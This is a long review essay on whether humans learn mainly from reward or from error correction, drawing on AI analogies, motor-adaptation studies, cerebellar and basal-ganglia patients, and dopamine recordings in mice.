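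Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety and the brain, argues in *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* that perception in particular should not learn from reward, because this would lead to wishful thinking, in which people see whatever is pleasant to see. In an example he added later, a student enjoys finding an A+ on a school report. The enjoyment depends on the student's own reading of the page, since the brainstem can't read English. If that enjoyment trained the reading, the student could get more of it by learning to see an A+ where the page has a C.

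One reader objected that reward can train vision, as it did in DeepMind's program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. The score trained the program's visual layers too. Byrnes replied that the game computes the score, so the program can't raise it by misreading the screen. The program can also keep learning after a serious mistake. If it mistakes a snake pit for safe ground, it loses the game and plays again, but an animal may die.

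Another reader pointed out that experts learn to see differently as they acquire a skill. Byrnes accepts that reward influences perception indirectly in this way. He suggests that reward directs attention, and that the visual areas learn faster about whatever a person attends to, but still from prediction errors. He also now limits his claim to early sensory processing, since at least one higher visual area receives signals from the brain's reward circuits. He argues from what would be good design rather than from measurements of the brain, but he makes a strong case against letting reward train the same perceptions that determine how much reward a person feels.

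### Supervised learning inside other kinds of learning

Rothschild, also a philosopher, argues more generally in an unpublished draft of June 2026 that if today's AI systems were good models of human learning, something close to supervised learning would be at the core of how people learn. He thinks people underrate how many recent successes in AI came from recasting a problem as a supervised one.

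Engineers can use supervised learning even for tasks with no obvious right answer, such as drawing a new cat. To train an image generator, they take an existing picture, add random noise to it and train a network to predict the noise. They know what noise they added, so every picture comes with its label. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it bit by bit until a new picture is left.

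Rothschild's most important example is temporal-difference learning, because it comes from reinforcement learning itself. Like Barto, he considers its predictions supervised, because the targets come from later experience. In the example of the light and the juice, the value of the pause was the label for the value of the light. Rothschild accepts Sutton's claim that labelled examples don't occur in nature, but he suggests that brains may construct their own. He cites predictive processing and the dopamine recordings as signs that they do.

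This claim would be weak if attaching a score to any problem were enough to make it supervised. Rothschild recognizes this problem and says the real discovery is that networks can solve these particular versions of the problems. They can't solve every version; for example, general-purpose networks don't work out Newton's laws from watching objects that obey them unless engineers give them special help.

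Rothschild's abstract describes supervised learning as learning from "evaluative feedback", which is what Barto and Dietterich say a reward provides, but his examples fit the narrower definition, in which the learner is given a target. Good predictions also don't choose actions by themselves. A chess program knows the rules, so it can compute the position that each legal move leads to and pick the most promising, but someone in a new job doesn't know where each action leads and has to try some of them. Rothschild's argument therefore supports the view that much of learning from reward consists of prediction, which Barto would accept, but it doesn't make trial and error unnecessary.

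### What people learn from each other

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, said on an October 2025 episode of Patel's podcast that "humans don't use reinforcement learning". When a language model learns mathematics from reward, he explained, it might make a hundred attempts at a problem, of which three reach the right answer. The training then makes every step of those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. He thinks a person would never make a hundred attempts, and would go back over a successful one to see which parts had worked.

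This helps the error-correction view less than it might seem to, because Karpathy says only that people do "something different", not that they learn from labels or signed errors. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports his view that people use more powerful and efficient methods, which nobody has yet properly invented for machines. He makes an exception for simple motor tasks, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, but signed errors are easiest to get in these tasks. His criticism also applies mainly to algorithms that credit every step of an attempt equally, whereas TD learning gives each step its own error.

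Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagrees with Karpathy in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He thinks people do use reinforcement learning on intellectual tasks, because assuming so helps him predict his own and other people's behavior. Neither he nor Karpathy offers an experiment to support his view.

A teacher can help a student learn more from each attempt. In Byrnes's example, a teacher who calls an essay bad can add that the next one should have shorter paragraphs. Teachers can also hand out a model essay.

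Patel makes a broader case for learning from others in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, his reply to Sutton. People alive today inherited their languages, their legal systems and most of the knowledge that went into their phones from earlier generations. Patel thinks this is more like imitation than reinforcement learning from scratch. But he doesn't think people literally do what a language model does in training. He suggests supervised learning may resemble human cultural learning about as much as a plane resembles a bird.

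He also argues that imitation is reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which a language model guesses one word and gets more reward the better it predicted the true one. This is Barto and Dietterich's conversion of labels into rewards, and it leaves out imitation's main advantage, that the learner is told the right word.

Patel concedes that imitation may be unnecessary in the long run. The Go program AlphaGo began by learning from human games. AlphaZero learned without them and became the stronger player, though both surpassed every human. But AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself, while a young seal hunter can't risk many failed hunts, so imitation probably matters more to people than to machines.

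### The missing label

Even a perfect demonstration of a movement doesn't show the learner which muscle commands to use. An apprentice can watch a potter's hands but can't see the commands sent to the potter's muscles, and those commands might not suit the apprentice's arms anyway. This is the hardest problem for the error-correction view, and it arises in all learning of movement. Like the darts player, learners see where their movement went but not which command would have been right, which is what they are trying to learn.

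One solution is for the learner to make random movements, record which command led to which outcome, and then train a network to predict the command from the outcome. This fails when different commands have the same outcome. For example, a robot arm with two 30-centimetre segments and an elbow that bends either way can touch a point 42.4 centimetres from its shoulder with the elbow at a right angle to the left or to the right. A network trained on both commands tends to average them, which straightens the arm and makes it overshoot the point by 17.6 centimetres.

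Jordan and Rumelhart (1991) proposed a better solution in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*, and developed it in a longer paper in 1992. The learner first acquires a forward model, which predicts the outcome of a command. It does this by ordinary supervised learning, with the outcome it observes as the label. It then uses the model in reverse to work out how changing the command would change the outcome, which lets it convert an error in the outcome into an error in the command.

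Write u for the command, y for the outcome and y* for the desired outcome. Let m be the forward model's estimate of how much y changes when u goes up by one unit. The correction is:

u ← u + η·m·(y* − y)

Suppose a dart lands 4 centimetres to the left of the centre, and the player's model predicts that each extra unit of wrist turn moves it 2 centimetres to the right. With η = 0.25, the correction is 0.25 × 2 × 4 = 2 units, which brings the next dart to the centre if the model is right. The throws can still improve if the model is fairly inaccurate. If each unit really moves the dart 3 centimetres to the right, the next throw lands 2 centimetres to the right of the centre, the one after that lands 1 centimetre to the left, and the miss keeps halving. But if the model also gets the direction wrong, so that m = −2, the misses grow from 4 centimetres to 10 and then 25.

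This method also avoids the robot arm's averaging problem, because the learner improves the command it is already using instead of mixing it with others. It also answers Sutton's point that a baby has no targets for the movements that would produce its mother's sounds, because the baby can use the sound itself as a target. If it has learned from babbling how its mouth affects what it hears, it can use a wrong sound to correct its movements. Babbling is still a form of exploration, though, even if nobody rewards it.

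It is much less certain that the brain can run a model in reverse. Rothschild acknowledges that AI systems use learning algorithms with no known biological counterpart. Another proposal doesn't need the reverse step. When a reach goes off course, the body already makes rough corrections along the way, and the brain could use those corrective commands as the error signal for the next reach.

The cerebellum has a similar problem, because each of its neurons needs an error signal that applies to its own firing. *Cerebellar learning using perturbations* (2018) reports a simulation in which the Marr–Albus–Ito rule reduced the average signed error of a group of output neurons but not their unsigned error. The signed average can be zero even when one neuron fires ten times too many and another ten too few. The paper proposes instead that the cerebellum makes small changes to a movement and learns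 from their effects on the error. *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning in continuous time* (2025) goes further and models the cerebellum as a reinforcement learner. If either proposal is right, the cerebellum uses trial and error, even though the best-known theory of learning by error correction is about the cerebellum.

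## The case that the brain uses several kinds of learning

The best evidence for learning from reward comes from dopamine neurons and the striatum, and the best evidence for learning from errors comes from the cerebellum. In 1999 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that different parts of the brain use different kinds of learning. He suggested that the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the striatum, do reinforcement learning, and that the cerebellum does supervised learning. He also suggested that the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, does unsupervised learning, which means finding patterns in data without labels or rewards.

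The scheme sorts parts of the brain by how they learn, so all three parts can contribute to one skill. When someone takes up tennis, the cortex might learn to recognise an opponent's stance, the basal ganglia might learn which serves win points, and the cerebellum might correct a swing that keeps sending the ball long.

Doya's claim about the cortex allows for learning that the delta rule can't explain. Kamin's rats learned almost nothing about a tone when a light already predicted the shock. But when people or animals watch or listen to events that occur together, with no reward at stake, they can learn about a new cue more easily if it appears beside a familiar one. Ferrari, de Lange and Akrami (2026), in *Where learning paths meet*, suggest that the results differ because the two kinds of learning have different purposes. A redundant cue doesn't help an animal predict reward, but it does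 help the animal learn how its world is structured.

The term "unsupervised learning" covers two different processes. Some of the models that Ferrari and colleagues review predict the next event and adjust when the prediction is wrong, which is self-supervised learning. Others compute no error and instead strengthen the links between things that often occur together, while other links fade. Researchers have not settled which of these the cortex does.

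### Learning where actions lead

Doya's account of reinforcement learning also needs refining. The TD learner in the earlier examples stores only values, such as how good a junction is, and not what lies beyond it. A model-based reinforcement learner also learns where each action leads and uses that knowledge to plan.

Suppose a rat can go through a left or a right door, and at first it expects either door to lead to a blue room or a white room with equal probability. It goes left and finds itself in the blue room. The state prediction error is the gap between what happened, which counts as 1, and the probability the rat had given it:

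T ← T + η(1 − T)

Here T is the estimated probability that the left door leads to the blue room. With a learning rate η of 0.2, the first trip through the left door raises T from 0.5 to 0.6, and the estimate for the white room falls to 0.4. After ten trips, T is about 0.95. There has been no food, so the reward prediction error has been 0 throughout.

Now the experimenter puts the rat straight into the blue room and feeds it there. A model-based learner can work out that the left door is worth about 0.95 of a meal and the right door only 0.5, so it goes left the next time it chooses. A learner that stores only the value of each door still values both at 0, because it has never eaten after going through either.

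The equation is the delta rule again, with the room as the label, so model-based reinforcement learning includes the same self-supervised part as Sutton's model of the mind. Jan Gläscher and colleagues looked for state prediction errors in people's brains in 2010. Ferrari and colleagues report that activity in several prefrontal areas, the posterior parietal cortex and the striatum follows these errors from trial to trial, though they consider the evidence less established than the evidence for reward prediction errors. If the striatum responds to both kinds of error, it isn't purely a reward system.

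### Dopamine as a supervisory signal

In *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies*, Steven Byrnes argues that different dopamine signals serve different kinds of learning. He accepts that some carry reward prediction errors, which help an animal find good actions among a vast number of possible ones. He thinks others act as supervised learning signals for circuits that each control one quantity.

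His example is salivation. Suppose one circuit learns when to signal the brainstem that saliva is needed. If the animal suddenly has a mouthful of salt, the brainstem detects this through the taste buds, which means the animal should have started salivating a moment earlier. A dopamine signal from the brainstem can then correct the circuit. The circuit's output is a single quantity that can only be too high or too low, so one signed signal is enough to show which way to change it. No such signal could correct a whole plan for the afternoon, since nobody knows what the right plan would have been.

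Byrnes calls his reasons for believing this about mammals "indirect and suggestive". He has better evidence from fruit flies. In the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain, each output neuron more or less has its own dopamine signal. One output neuron triggers an alerting response, and its dopamine signal seems to mean that the alert was unnecessary. The signal weakens the response to whatever the fly is smelling, so the fly stops reacting to familiar smells but still reacts to new ones. This shows that dopamine can work as a supervisory signal in an animal, but not that it does so in people, whose last common ancestor with flies lived hundreds of millions of years ago.

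If Byrnes is right, a burst of dopamine is not by itself evidence of reinforcement learning. A researcher would also have to know which circuit receives the dopamine and whether the signal is used to evaluate an action or to correct an output.

### The same movement learned in two ways

In *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation*, Izawa and Shadmehr (2011) found that different kinds of learning produced different results in reaching movements. Volunteers swept a cursor through a target 10 centimetres away while a screen hid their arm, and the computer slowly rotated the cursor's path by up to 8 degrees. One group saw the cursor throughout, and the target exploded when they hit it. Another group never saw the cursor, so the explosions were their only feedback.

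The two groups changed their movements by almost the same amount, 7.63 degrees with the cursor and 7.49 without it, but they differed in where they thought their hands had been. After a reach, the volunteers pointed with their left hand to where they thought their unseen right hand had crossed the target area. Once they had adapted, the cursor group's estimates had moved 8.8 degrees to the left of the hand's true position, towards where the cursor would have been. The reward group's estimates had not moved significantly.

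Izawa and Shadmehr also had other people practise with a target straight ahead, then tested them without feedback on targets up to 30 degrees to either side. Those who had practised with the cursor carried over more of the adjustment to these targets than those who had practised with rewards alone. This suggests that sensory errors change a person's general model of how the hand moves, whereas rewards change what the person does in one situation.

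A third group saw the cursor only for a fifth of a second at the end of each reach. Their sense of where their hand was shifted by an intermediate amount, and the people whose estimates shifted most were also the ones whose adjustment spread furthest. When Izawa and Shadmehr fitted a model with both kinds of learning, it attributed 4.5 degrees of this group's change to sensory errors and 3.3 degrees to reward. For the group with the full cursor, the split was 7.8 and 0.3. (The reported statistics imply only about 20 people in these two groups together.)

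Those splits are the weakest part of the result. *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* points out that the aim that minimised error in this experiment also earned the most hits, so it is hard to tell which goal people were pursuing. The objection doesn't affect the group without a cursor, who had no visual error to learn from. But their success doesn't prove that they computed reward prediction errors. In *Interference and Shaping in Sensorimotor Adaptations with Rewards*, a model that reinforces successful movements without learning to predict reward also reproduces the results for a single target.

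### People with cerebellar damage

If the cerebellum learns from errors and some other part of the brain learns from reward, people with a damaged cerebellum should still be able to learn from reward. *Effective reinforcement learning following cerebellar damage* (Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian, 2015) tested this on 12 patients with cerebellar degeneration and 12 healthy people of about the same age. Everyone learned to counter a 15-degree rotation, on one day by watching the cursor and on another from success or failure alone. Afterwards they made 100 more reaches with no feedback.

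With a fixed target zone in the reward task, slow learners can fall so far behind the rotation that they stop getting any rewards to learn from. Therrien and colleagues therefore rewarded any reach that countered the rotation by more than the average of the person's last ten reaches, as long as it didn't overshoot the final zone.

With the cursor visible, the patients appeared to adapt almost completely, but as soon as it disappeared, their reaches went back to nearly where they had started. The paths of their hands showed that they had set off roughly towards where they saw the target and then steered by watching the cursor, so they had corrected each reach without learning much for the next one. Under reward, they learned less than the healthy group and on average never got as far as the final target zone, but they kept almost all of what they learned.

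Sixty healthy young adults, in three groups of 20, showed a milder version of the same pattern. They learned from either kind of feedback, but by the end of the reaches without feedback, those who learned from the cursor had lost more of the adjustment than those who learned from a fixed reward zone.

Therrien and colleagues wanted to know why the patients learned less from reward if the mechanism was intact. In their model, each reach has three components:

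reach = x + e + m

Here x is the angle the person currently thinks is right, e is a deliberate variation (exploration), and m is motor noise, which the person doesn't know about. After a success, x becomes x + e, and after a failure it stays the same.

Suppose x is 5 degrees, the recent average is also 5, and the person needs to turn further. On one reach, e is +2 and m is 0. The hand goes to 7 degrees and earns a reward, so x rises to 7, which is the right direction. On another reach from the same starting point, e is −2 and m is +4. The hand again goes to 7 degrees and earns a reward, but only because of the noise. The person credits the exploration, so x falls to 3, which is the wrong direction.

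The patients succeeded on only 57 per cent of reaches, against 73 per cent for healthy people of their age. When Therrien and colleagues fitted the model to each person's reaches, the patients had more motor noise than the healthy group but about as much exploration. This suggests that the patients had trouble telling which movement had earned the reward, rather than trouble learning from rewards as such.

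A later experiment by the same researchers casts doubt on this. They added artificial noise to healthy people's reaches to match the patients' noise, and this impaired learning from reward. But as Vassiliadis, Derosiere and Duque (2019) point out in *Beyond Motor Noise*, the healthy people still did much better than the patients had. Patients might also have a poorer sense of where their arm is, though clinical tests had found no such loss. Vassiliadis and colleagues think that cerebellar damage may impair learning from reward directly, and they cite an earlier study in which patients had trouble with a reward-based choice task that needed only very simple movements. They also acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because the healthy people were about 25 years old on average and the patients about 61.

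Besides the cerebellar patients, Doya's scheme needs evidence from people with damaged basal ganglia who can learn from errors but not from reward. *The interplay between cerebellum and basal ganglia in motor adaptation* (Todorov, Capps and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Gutierrez-Garralda and colleagues that comes close to providing this. Volunteers threw balls at a target while wearing prisms. When the prisms only shifted the scene sideways, people adapted whether or not their basal ganglia were healthy. When the prisms reversed the scene, so that a miss to the left looked like a miss to the right, healthy people still adapted but those with impaired basal ganglia did not.

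When the scene is reversed, error correction makes the misses grow, as it did for the darts player whose model had the direction wrong. Healthy people presumably ignored the direction of the miss and learned from hits instead. Together, the results from the two groups of patients are good evidence for at least two learning mechanisms that depend on different parts of the brain.

### Reward in the cerebellum, errors in the basal ganglia

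The evidence that the brain has two learning mechanisms is stronger than the evidence that they are clearly separate. Anatomists have found pathways from the cerebellum to the striatum and the dopamine neurons, and from the basal ganglia back to the cerebellum. Recordings show that the cerebellum and the basal ganglia each receive some of the information expected in the other.

In the Marr–Albus–Ito theory, a climbing fibre signals an error by triggering a distinctive burst, called a complex spike, in a Purkinje cell. *Mid-lateral cerebellar complex spikes encode multiple independent reward-related signals during reinforcement learning* (Sendhilnathan, Ipata and Goldberg, 2021) reports recordings of these spikes in 25 Purkinje cells from two monkeys. The monkeys learned by trial and error which of two symbols meant "lift the left hand" and which meant "lift the right", and got a drink for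 each correct choice. They already knew how to make the movements, so they had no movement errors to correct.

The complex spikes still changed during learning. While the symbols were new, the spikes in some of the cells became more frequent after the symbol appeared and after the monkey's choice. They returned to normal once the monkey had learned the symbols. They also responded to a cue at the start of each trial, which may have signalled that a reward was available. They followed the general risk of failure but did not differ between correct and wrong choices. The same cells' ordinary firing reflected the outcome of the latest choice, but Sendhilnathan and colleagues found no sign that this resulted from learning driven by the complex spikes.

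These results are evidence against the idea that complex spikes always deliver a correction. They don't refute the theory for blinking or reaching, where there is a movement to correct. The recordings could also have missed a small difference between right and wrong choices, because they covered only 25 cells, which produced complex spikes on only about a fifth of trials.

In *The Substantia Nigra Pars Reticulata Modulates Error-Based Saccadic Learning in Monkeys*, Kojima and May (2021) tested whether the basal ganglia influence how the brain corrects eye movements. A monkey looks towards a spot of light, and while its eyes are moving, a computer shifts the spot 4 degrees back. The eyes overshoot, and over hundreds of trials the monkey learns to make a shorter eye movement. Researchers had long attributed this learning to the cerebellum.

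Kojima and May used injections to temporarily switch off a part of the basal ganglia that sends output to the eye-movement system, on one side of the brain at a time. In six sessions with two monkeys, eye movements towards the injected side adapted about 4 per cent faster than in 18 control sessions, and movements away from it adapted about 3 per cent more slowly. The basal ganglia normally inhibit the structure thought to provide the error signal, so Kojima and May infer that removing the inhibition strengthened the error signal.

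The effect is small, but it was in the same direction in all six successful sessions. In one further session the drug seems to have missed its target, and the eyes adapted 3 per cent more slowly than in the control sessions, which suggests how much the figure can vary for other reasons. If the effect is real, the basal ganglia can adjust how strongly the brain responds to an error, but the brain still learns from the error.

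*The Cerebellum and Striatum in Reward Processing* (Popal, Quarmley and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, presents a brain-imaging result as support for Doya's division. The researchers scanned 61 adolescents and young adults, who believed that strangers their own age had rated their photographs. In some rounds the participants had to guess which of two strangers liked them, and in others which one disliked them. In a similar game, they had to guess which door hid a 25-cent gain or, in other rounds, a 25-cent loss. A correct guess in either game could therefore bring good or bad news.

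A system that learns only from reward should respond differently to the two kinds of correct guess, while one that learns only from accuracy should respond to both in the same way. Popal and colleagues compared the patterns of brain activity that followed each kind. The average correlation between the patterns was 0.09 in a region at the back of the cerebellum and 0.02 in the lower part of the striatum. They conclude that the cerebellum responds more to accuracy than to reward.

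This is weak support. All the correlations are close to zero, and a region of the cerebellum that controls movement, included for comparison, scored 0.07. People may also find it satisfying to be right about bad news, in which case accuracy is itself a reward. Above all, the volunteers had nothing to learn, as Popal and colleagues acknowledge, so the scans can't show what either region uses as a teaching signal.

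### Switches and hand-overs

Defenders of the division have amended it in two main ways. One, proposed by Todorov and colleagues, adds a circuit that adjusts how much each region learns. In their computer model, the cerebellum and the basal ganglia interfere with each other if both learn at full strength. The added circuit monitors whether error correction is working. When error correction fails, the circuit slows learning in the cerebellum and lets dopamine drive learning in the basal ganglia.

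Whether switching from error correction to reward would help depends on the geometry of the task. If the computer rotates the scene by 30 degrees, the learner's corrections are also off by 30 degrees, but 87 per cent of each correction (the cosine of 30 degrees) still goes the right way. At 90 degrees, the corrections go sideways and don't reduce the error. With a mirror image, left–right corrections go backwards. So the model adapts to a 30-degree rotation by error correction, but adapts to a 90-degree rotation or a reflection only with reward.

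The switch explains the prism experiment, but Todorov and colleagues designed the switch with that experiment in mind, so the match isn't an independent test. Their claim that learning is efficient only when one mechanism is active at a time is more open to challenge. Izawa and Shadmehr estimated from their model that both mechanisms were active in the people who saw the cursor only briefly. If that estimate is right, the brain can't simply switch from one mechanism to the other.

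The other amendment is what Daniele Caligiore and colleagues call "super learning". As Popal and colleagues describe it, the striatum finds successful actions by trial and error and then marks them as correct for the cerebellum, which learns them more slowly by supervised learning. This would supply the missing labels for a completely new skill and explain why the cerebellum has reward signals.

But if the striatum labels actions for the cerebellum through the climbing fibres, complex spikes should differ between successful and failed choices, and in Sendhilnathan's monkeys they did not. Cerebellar patients should also have trouble keeping what they learn from reward, and Therrien's patients kept nearly all of it. Defenders can reasonably reply that the labels travel by another route, or that the hand-over takes days and the patients made only 100 reaches without feedback. But the theory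 doesn't predict much if it allows any route and any delay.

The wiring of the cerebellum looks much the same everywhere, and some researchers conclude that it performs the same supervised computation everywhere, for understanding jokes as well as for playing tennis. Others think that the same wiring can do different things depending on its inputs. The first view is easier to refute, since finding one region that learns from reward would be enough. The second fits almost any recording unless its defenders say in advance which inputs produce which kind of learning.

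An experiment could test Doya's division more directly by using a task in which correcting errors and seeking reward lead people to aim in different directions. The computer would shift the cursor 10 degrees to the right on a random 30 per cent of reaches, and a reach would count as a hit if the cursor landed within 2 degrees of the target. A learner that corrects its errors will settle on average at 3 degrees to the left of the target, which offsets the mean shift but misses every time. A learner that follows reward will aim straight at the target and hit it on 70 per cent of reaches. If Doya's division is right, damage to the cerebellum should weaken the tendency to aim to the left, and damage to the basal ganglia should weaken the tendency to aim straight at the target. If either kind of damage did the reverse, neither a switch nor a hand-over would obviously reconcile the result with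 the theory.

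## What dopamine recordings and choice experiments show

Researchers think that people learn from reward mainly because of two kinds of evidence. Dopamine neurons behave as if they signal reward prediction errors, as Schultz and colleagues described in 1997, and RL models fit the choices that people make in the laboratory. Since 2022, several groups have argued that dopamine carries other information, either instead of prediction errors or as well as them. Others have found that choices that seem to result from RL may come from memory and habit.

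Most of the new dopamine experiments used mice or rats, because researchers can put sensors and optical fibres in their brains. The results therefore apply to people only if human dopamine works in much the same way.

### Looking back from the reward

A TD learner that hears a tone predicts what will follow, and corrects the prediction if it was wrong. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals instead learn by looking back from rewards. When a reward arrives, the animal searches its memory for what came before, and learns whether the tone precedes rewards more often than chance would explain. This could take much less effort than predicting what will follow every cue, because rewards are rare and most of what an animal sees and hears leads to nothing.

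Suppose a tone sounds ten times and a drop of sugar water follows each time. Another thirty drops arrive with no tone before them. Sugar still follows every tone, but only 10 of the 40 drops, or 25 per cent, follow a tone. An animal that remembers the 25 per cent can use Bayes' rule to work out how often sugar follows the tone: 0.25 × 40 drops ÷ 10 tones = 1. It can therefore predict rewards without computing a reward prediction error.

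In this causal account, dopamine marks an event whose cause is worth learning. Sugar is such an event from the start, and a tone becomes one when the animal learns that the tone causes sugar. Jeong and colleagues showed in simulations that this account reproduces many of the results that had supported reward prediction errors, including blocking. They then ran eleven tests on mice for which the two accounts predict different, often opposite, results. They measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum where most researchers expected to find reward prediction errors.

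In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals reward prediction error, the dopamine response should have started high, because the first drops were the least expected, and fallen a little as the mice came to expect sugar in that place. The causal account predicts a growing response, because the response depends on running estimates of how often rewards occur, and these start low. In every mouse the response grew and then levelled off at a high value. It also tended to be larger after a longer wait, whereas prediction error should be larger when a reward comes sooner than expected.

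In other tests, a tone came three seconds before the sugar. The mice learned to lick in anticipation, which gave the researchers a measure of what the mice expected.

| What happened | TD learning predicts | The causal account predicts | What dopamine did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice learned that the tone precedes sugar | The response to the tone grows in step with licking | It grows well before licking starts | It had peaked by the time licking started |
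| The wait became nine seconds for good | A smaller response to the tone, and a dip after three seconds | Little change, and no dip | No significant change, and no dip |
| The sugar stopped coming | The response to the tone disappears along with licking | It outlasts licking | It outlasted licking |
| A second tone sounded while sugar was still due from the first | A dip | A weaker but positive response | A weaker but positive response |

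The growing response to sugar is the hardest of these results for TD learning to explain, because no reward can be more surprising than one the animal did not expect at all. Jeong and colleagues reject the idea that the mice had to learn to value the sugar, because they licked eagerly from the first drop. This argument seems good but not conclusive, since the mice could have wanted the sugar from the start and still come to value it more later.

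### How defenders of reward prediction errors reply

Several of the other tests depend on how a TD learner represents its situation. The predicted dip at the second tone, for example, comes from a learner whose state resets at every tone and so doesn't include the sugar still due from the previous one. Under the Markov condition, though, a state should include everything that matters for what happens next. A better state would include the first tone, and the learning rule would stay the same. But if defenders of TD learning can choose a new kind of state for every experiment, the theory rules out very little.

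The causal account doesn't predict the gradual shift of the dopamine response from reward to cue that Amo and colleagues reported, because it doesn't divide the wait before a reward into steps.

The two sides have also argued about unannounced rewards. Jeong and colleagues found that when they added drops of sugar with no tone before them, the dopamine response to the tone faded faster than when they stopped the sugar altogether. A TD learner that estimates value only for the time between tone and sugar would not change its response, but one that also estimates value for the time between trials would. Its error at the tone is the value of the tone minus the value of waiting. Unannounced sugar raises the value of waiting, so the error shrinks.

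Qian and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations, and *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* describes and disputes it. In the earlier example, suppose a buzzer comes before each of the thirty extra drops. Only 25 per cent of drops follow the tone, with or without the buzzer, so the causal account seems to predict that the tone's link with sugar will weaken equally in both cases. TD learning predicts more weakening without the buzzer, because waiting in silence is worth more when extra sugar can come without warning. Qian and colleagues found more weakening when nothing announced the extra rewards.

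*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat the tone and the buzzer as the same kind of signal. Every drop would then still follow a signal, so the tone would keep its link to the drops. This could be true, but it means the causal account, like TD learning, needs an extra assumption to fit the data.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) continues the dispute by comparing when animals develop the dopamine burst at a cue and the dip when a reward fails to come. Under standard TD learning, the dip should appear at least as early as the burst. In the earlier example of the light and the juice, if the juice failed to arrive on the fourth trial, the error would be −0.875, while the error at the light would be only 0.5. In the recordings, the burst emerged after about 25 trials on which the reward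 failed to come, but the dip emerged only after about 107. The paper notes that a TD model could explain this if it learned the timing of the reward later, but such a model wouldn't explain the gradual backward movement that Amo and colleagues saw.

*Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* keeps TD learning but questions how researchers interpret licking. TD learning doesn't specify how predictions turn into licks, so researchers have to assume a link, usually that licking follows value. When rewards also arrived without a cue, licking followed dopamine more closely than it followed value. A mismatch between licking and dopamine is therefore weaker evidence against TD learning than it appears. But this doesn't explain why Jeong's mice stopped licking while their dopamine response to the tone continued.

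In a third account, *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) argue that how much animals learn from a cue depends on how much it reveals about when the reward will come. A tone three seconds before each drop of sugar reveals a lot if the drops are usually two minutes apart, but little if they are six seconds apart. They report that this account predicts behaviour across species and that dopamine responses to cues fit it too.

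The strongest results here count against one version of TD learning, in which the learner tracks time from each cue and resets at the next. They don't show that reward is unimportant. In the causal account, reward makes a mouse look for causes. But if the account is right, the mouse learns a map of which events lead to which, and that is closer to model-based learning than to storing a value for each cue.

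### Surprise without value

Someone who expects a strawberry milkshake and gets a chocolate one they like just as much has a reward prediction error of 0, even though they were wrong about the flavour. If dopamine signals only reward prediction errors, it should not respond to such mistakes. In *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors*, Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025) review studies of rats and people that test this, and conclude that dopamine carries much richer information than value alone. One study they cite, Howard and Kahnt (2018), found signals of errors about which reward arrived in the human midbrain, where the dopamine neurons are.

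Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, used cues with no value at all. Their rats first learned, without any reward, that one neutral cue follows another. The rats could be wrong about which cue would come next, but the reward prediction error should have been 0 because neither cue had any value. Dopamine release still tracked these mistakes, both in the nucleus accumbens and in the upper, inner part of the striatum. When a reward later followed one of the cues, dopamine in the same two regions tracked errors in predicting it.

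Recordings like these don't show whether animals use the signal to learn. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, tested this by silencing dopamine neurons in animals trained with the cue after the reward, the reverse of the usual order. Animals trained this way normally link the cue with that particular reward and also learn that the cue signals the reward's absence. When the researchers silenced the neurons between the reward and the cue, both kinds of learning disappeared. Further checks showed that the cue had not become unpleasant or easy to overlook. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine is a general teaching signal, not a signal of value.

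Defenders of reward prediction errors could reply that surprise is itself rewarding to a curious animal. That would explain the responses to neutral cues, but it would need independent evidence, as would any drive added to the theory. Another possible reply is that different dopamine neurons compute reward prediction errors from different features of the situation, as Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their proposal explains why dopamine neurons respond in such varied ways, but it is less clear how it would explain errors about cues that have never been linked to reward.

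If the results with neutral cues hold up, they support the error-correction view, because a self-supervised learner corrects exactly this sort of mistake. They also support Byrnes's point that dopamine can drive learning that isn't reinforcement learning.

### Learning to repeat an action

Animals and people tend to repeat their past actions, whether or not those actions were rewarded. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal in mice that seems to train this tendency. The mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a burst of overlapping tones. They then earned a reward by going to the left or right port, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high.

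An action prediction error is the difference between what an animal did and how strongly it predicted doing that. For an action the mouse has just taken, the update has the same form as the one for the rat and its two doors:

A ← A + η(1 − A)

Here A is how strongly the mouse predicts the action when it hears the sound. The label is now the mouse's own action, so the error shrinks each time the mouse repeats that action. Reward doesn't appear in the update, so the mouse also learns a wrong action if it keeps repeating it.

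The researchers compared dopamine in the tail of the striatum, at the back, with dopamine in the ventral striatum. An action prediction error should shrink as the mouse settles into a routine, grow when a familiar movement follows an unfamiliar sound, and stay the same whatever the size of the reward. The signal in the tail met all three predictions. The signal in the ventral striatum fits a reward prediction error instead. Its response to the sound grew with training and was smaller when white noise replaced the familiar tones, and the signal also changed when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

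Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum as the mice moved to one side. Over the session, the mice came to favour that side when they heard the tones. Releasing the dopamine when the outcome arrived had no such effect. The mice neither sought out nor avoided places where they got the stimulation, so it doesn't seem to have acted as a reward.

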